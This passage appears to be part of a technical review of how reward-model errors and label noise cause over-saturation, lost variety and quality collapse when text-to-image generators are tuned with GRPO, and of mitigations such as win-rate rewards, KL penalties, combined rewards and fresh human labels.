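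### Which faults come from the labels

In the GenEval and lettering runs, software computed the rewards without any preference labels, and image quality still collapsed. Neither reward penalised blurred textures or ugly lighting, so images could get worse in both respects without scoring lower. Cleaner preference labels would not fix a reward that leaves out part of what people care about.

A generator can also lose variety when the labels are correct. If people's tastes split 60 to 40, a generator optimised against a reward model that represents the split perfectly can still produce what the majority prefers almost every time.

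Over-saturation is a better candidate for a fault caused by the labels. The same generator became over-saturated with one reward model and dark with another, so the reward must determine the direction of the change. But HPSv2's preference for bright, vivid images could come from annotators who liked such images, from the images they were given to compare, or from the network the reward model was built on.

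Researchers could separate these causes by reversing a known share of human labels, training a reward model on each version of the data, and tuning the same generator against each reward model. People would then judge the resulting images. No one seems to have published this experiment. Ban and colleagues varied the number of votes used to train their reward model, but not the votes' accuracy. Zhang and colleagues experimented with flipped labels, but they used Diffusion-DPO, which has no separate reward model.

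*Pref-GRPO* takes its reward from a judge model that compares images in pairs. In one test, the researchers reversed 10% of the judge's verdicts at random during training. The generator kept about 80% of its gain on UniGenBench, PickScore, UnifiedReward and T2I-CompBench, and 95% on GenEval. As with Zhang and colleagues' flipped labels, about 80% is the expected result if each reversed verdict cancels a correct one, because 90% correct minus 10% reversed leaves 80%.

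*Pref-GRPO* presents this as evidence that the method tolerates noisy human annotations, but such annotations would be a much harder test. The researchers drew new random errors at every step, so the errors favoured no particular kind of image and largely cancelled out. Errors in human labels would instead affect training through a reward model that repeats them. The result supports the idea that random errors mostly slow training, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the generator can exploit the same error thousands of times.

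### Four nearly equal scores

GRPO can turn a tiny error in the reward into a full-sized update, because it divides each image's lead over the group's average by the group's standard deviation. Consider two groups of four images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in a close group | 0.280 | 0.281 | 0.282 | 0.283 |
| Scores in a widely spread group | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
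| Advantages in either group | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

The close group's average is 0.2815 and its standard deviation is 0.0011. Its top image scores 0.0015 above the average, which becomes an advantage of 1.34. The top image in the other group scores 0.15 above its average, a hundred times as much, and gets the same advantage. The squared advantages in a group add up to the number of images, unless all the scores are identical. A prompt with four equally good images therefore influences training as much as a prompt on which two of the four images fail badly.

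Suppose the reward model's errors are typically about 0.002. The order of the images in the close group would be mostly random. If the errors were unrelated to any visible feature, the updates would largely cancel over many prompts. But if greater saturation reliably added 0.001 to the score, close groups would keep pushing the generator towards saturated images. This effect matters more as training continues, because a generator that loses variety makes more groups of similar images.

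*Pref-GRPO* calls the result an "illusory advantage". HPSv2's scores within a group vary less than UnifiedReward's, and training on HPSv2 went wrong sooner, which fits this explanation. But one comparison between two reward models is weak evidence, since they also differ in which images they score highly.

In groups of two, one image always gets an advantage of 1 and the other −1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), a theoretical paper, notes that the advantages then depend only on which output has the higher reward, not on the size of the difference.

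Leaving out the division restores the difference between the two groups, giving their top images advantages of 0.0015 and 0.15. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) argues that this helps but still doesn't separate useful differences from noise. A gap of 0.003 has the same effect whether it reflects a real improvement or an error. Prompts with widely spread scores would also dominate training, including those where a reward model has made a large mistake.

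### Replacing scores with comparisons

*Pref-GRPO* replaces each image's score with its win rate, the share of the group's other images that it beats in the judge's comparisons:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

The sum counts the comparisons that image $i$ wins in a group of $G$ images. Training FLUX.1 dev this way gave a UniGenBench score of 69.5, compared with 63.6 for training on UnifiedReward's scores, and avoided the dark images. With eight images per prompt, the comparisons increased the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step.

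The paper's explanation is that the images' win rates are further apart than their scores. But GRPO divides by the spread within each group, which removes this benefit. In the close group above, the win rates would be 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages would again be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Win rates limit the influence of outliers. If one image in a group of eight scores far above seven equal ones, its advantage is 2.65 when calculated from scores. When calculated from win rates that give a complete ranking, the highest advantage is 1.53. The reward model may be overrating an image with an unusually high score, so limiting that image's influence could slow over-optimisation. It would not stop a bias that affects the order of ordinary images.

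The researchers also kept UnifiedReward as the reward model but converted its scores into win rates. This substantially reduced the drift towards dark images, but raised the UniGenBench score only from 63.6 to 64.3. Most of the gain on that benchmark therefore came from the judge that compares images directly, which may simply be a better judge.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty for moving away from the starting generator works particularly well against errors that favour rare images. In the example with garish colours, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the share of garish images after training from 96% to 0.7%. The same increase would reduce a real improvement much less. If half of the starting images were sharp and the rest blurred, and the reward correctly gave sharp images one extra point, 88% of the images would be sharp after training with $\beta = 0.5$.

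The penalty protects much less against an error that favours a common feature. If the reward model wrongly gave one extra point to a style found in half of the starting images, the same calculation would put that style in 88% of the output. The penalty depends only on how far the generator has moved, not on whether people would approve of the change.

Liu and colleagues' experiments with Flow-GRPO support using a KL penalty. SD3.5 Medium reached a GenEval score of 0.95 with or without the penalty, but its DeQA score was 4.01 with it and 2.77 without. For lettering, accuracy was 0.92 with the penalty instead of 0.93, and DeQA was 4.06 instead of 3.66. When they trained on PickScore, the penalty prevented the collapse into one style and lowered the reward by only 0.1 points. Training took longer with the penalty, and over-optimisation still occurred on some prompts.

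Two papers report similar benefits. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) trains generators that produce discrete image tokens. Runs with and without the penalty both reached a GenEval score of 0.93 after 3,300 steps, but the penalty improved most of the other scores. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained a version of FLUX.2 on several rewards at once. A moderate penalty reduced early over-optimisation of PickScore and HPSv2 without lowering any final reward.

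Xue and colleagues' finding that the penalty makes little difference may not apply to every combination of generator and reward. When they trained FLUX.1 dev on HPS v2.1 alone, it lost about 10 points on GenEval, the kind of side effect that the penalty reduced elsewhere.

Early stopping is easier, since the developer only has to keep a version of the generator from before the images deteriorate. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects that this does not remove the cause of the problem. Stopping early also gives up any improvement that further training would have brought. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, the generator reached a high reward with little loss of quality under the KL penalty, whereas stopping the unpenalised run early would have meant a lower reward.

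The developer also needs a reliable way to decide when to stop training. Kim and colleagues kept the version with the most images that scored higher than the original generator's, choosing the earliest if several tied. The scores came from the reward model used in training, so this rule cannot detect images that the model overrates. A different preference model would be a better check, but it may overrate the same images, as the over-saturated images from FLUX.1 dev showed. Human ratings of a few hundred images from successive versions would be safer.

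### Combining reward models

Adding a second reward can protect qualities that the first one misses. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX.1 dev on HPS v2.1 alone, its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561. When they added CLIP as a second reward, the score rose to 0.687 and the images looked more natural. The HPS score increased by 0.039 instead of 0.068, so adding CLIP removed some of the gain that had come at the expense of following the prompts.

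Xue and colleagues normalise each reward within the group before adding them, so that a reward with a large numerical scale doesn't dominate the other. But this also gives a reward whose scores barely differ between images as much influence as one whose scores differ widely, which is the same weakness as in the group of four.

Other tests of combined rewards had mixed results. In *Pref-GRPO*, training FLUX.1 dev on HPSv2 and CLIP together brought its UniGenBench score back to 61.8, slightly above the original 61.3, but did not eliminate over-saturation. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, combining HPS with an object detector made training more stable, but the images were still over-saturated and contained distorted objects. Neither reward reliably detects distortion, so averaging them could not have prevented it.

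Combining models works best when their errors are unrelated, which is doubtful for HPSv2 and CLIP because one is built on the other.

Kim and colleagues also subtract a penalty when reward models disagree. If two models give an image 0.9 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the variance is 0.04, so a penalty weight of 1 gives a reward of 0.66. This lowers the reward when only one model scores an image too highly, but not when both do so equally.

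### Adjusting for confidence

Kim and colleagues' main method, TextNorm, tests whether a reward model can tell the right prompt from similar wrong ones. For a picture of three deer, the wrong prompts might ask for two deer or four. The adjusted reward is

$$\tilde r(c,x) = \frac{e^{r(c,x)/\tau}}{e^{r(c,x)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{r(c_j,x)/\tau}}$$

where $c_j$ are the wrong prompts and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences count. Suppose that $\tau$ is 1, there is one wrong prompt, and the picture scores 1 for the right prompt. If it scores 0.9 for the wrong prompt, the adjusted reward is only 0.52. If it scores −1 for the wrong prompt, the adjusted reward is 0.88.

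To test TextNorm, which combined PickScore and ImageReward, Kim and colleagues had three people judge whether each of 27,500 images matched its prompt. For prompts that specified a number of objects, PickScore scored a matching image above a non-matching one 73% of the time, and TextNorm did so 81% of the time.

They then tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 and had people compare the results. With a relatively gentle method that trains on the ten highest-scoring of 100 images for each prompt, TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons on prompt matching as it lost, with similar image quality. With DDPO, TextNorm's advantage in prompt matching was larger, but image quality was worse.

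Kim and colleagues suspect that quality suffered because they chose TextNorm's settings using labels mainly about how well images matched their prompts. There may be a more basic reason, because if beauty adds the same amount to an image's score for every prompt, that amount cancels out of the fraction in TextNorm's formula. TextNorm would then remove a reward model's general bias towards saturated colours, but also its reward for good lighting.

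This kind of confidence does not depend on how consistently people labelled similar images. A reward model can assign a high probability to a picture showing three deer and still be poor at predicting whether people would like it. GARDO, described in Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO methods, is closer to an adjustment for unreliable preferences. It adds a penalty only where the reward model is highly uncertain, so the generator has more freedom elsewhere. It also gradually updates the normally frozen copy used in the KL penalty, which lets the generator keep improving but could also let it drift slowly towards an error.

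A reward model's score may also change sharply when an image changes in ways that people can hardly see. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) smooths the reward with respect to small changes in both the image and the reward model's parameters, then trains the generator on the smoothed version. This should help against errors that depend on a delicate pattern of pixels, but it would not remove a consistent bias towards vivid colours.

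### Keeping the images varied

Some methods address the loss of variety directly. According to the survey, DiverseGRPO sorts the images for each prompt into clusters with similar content and adds a bonus to each image's reward:

$$r_i' = r_i + \frac{\lambda}{|C_i|}$$

Here $|C_i|$ is the number of images in the same cluster and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. If six of eight images are photographs and two are watercolours, each watercolour gets three times the bonus of each photograph. The method also applies a stronger KL penalty during the early denoising steps. According to the survey, the method increased a measure of variety by 13% to 18% without lowering quality.

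D²-Align instead looks for a direction in the reward model's internal representation that corresponds to the style the model scores highest, and removes that direction. This could reduce the effect of a set of annotators with skewed tastes. But people may sincerely prefer that style, and the reward model alone is not enough to tell whether the high scores are a bias or an accurate summary of what people chose.

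### Fresh human labels

Human labels are most useful on images that the tuned generator makes. In the example with garish colours, a random sample of 100 images from the starting generator would have only about a 10% chance of including any garish ones. After training, about 96 of 100 would be garish, and even a few people looking at them would notice immediately. Training the reward model on labels for these images would correct the error, but further tuning might exploit another, so the developer would need to repeat the check.

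*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* calls collecting human feedback during training impractical. That is true if a person must judge every image, since GRPO may need scores for dozens of images per prompt over thousands of steps. Checking a small sample every few hundred steps would require far fewer judgements. Hiranaka and colleagues' experiments with a single prompt show that people can supply all the feedback when the task is narrow enough.

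Hong and colleagues tested a related approach that uses very few labels. They collected about 200 generated images with and without visible faults, then automatically refined a vision-language model's instructions until the model could tell the two kinds apart. The resulting reward, ArtifactReward, is the probability the model assigns to the answer "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic faults. It scored the faultless image higher in 80% of 202 pairs, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best existing reward model they tested.

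Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised Janus-Pro's realism score on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55, perhaps because the generator relied less on striking colours. Adding ArtifactReward to the object detector and to the other reward combinations also improved realism. A small number of labels can therefore help a lot when they target a fault that the main reward misses. But someone first has to notice the fault, and the new reward may miss other faults.

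### What developers disclose

Companies that release image generators publish more about their methods than about their labels. Xue and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, the maker of Seedream, wrote in May 2025 that production models relied mainly on DPO and ReFL because earlier reinforcement-learning methods were unstable at large scale. The growth of GRPO research since then may have changed this.

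The experiments used public models: generators including FLUX.1 dev and a version of HunyuanVideo restricted to single images, and the HPS v2.1 reward model. Artists consistently preferred the tuned version of FLUX.1 dev to the original on 240 in-house prompts. This is good evidence that optimising a learned reward can improve images, but comparing two versions does not show how much longer training could continue before people preferred an earlier version.

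*Pref-GRPO*, whose authors include members of Tencent's Hunyuan team, also tuned FLUX.1 dev rather than one of Tencent's own image generators. These papers indicate which methods the companies' researchers consider promising, but they do not establish how ByteDance trained Seedream or Tencent trained HunyuanImage.

The technical reports on Qwen-Image and ERNIE-Image are more direct, since they describe the preference tuning of released models. To estimate how much label noise affected such a model, outsiders would also need to know how many labels were used, how often annotators agreed, and how people rated successive versions during training. They could then begin to tell whether a generator's glossy style reflects what most annotators wanted or an error that training amplified.
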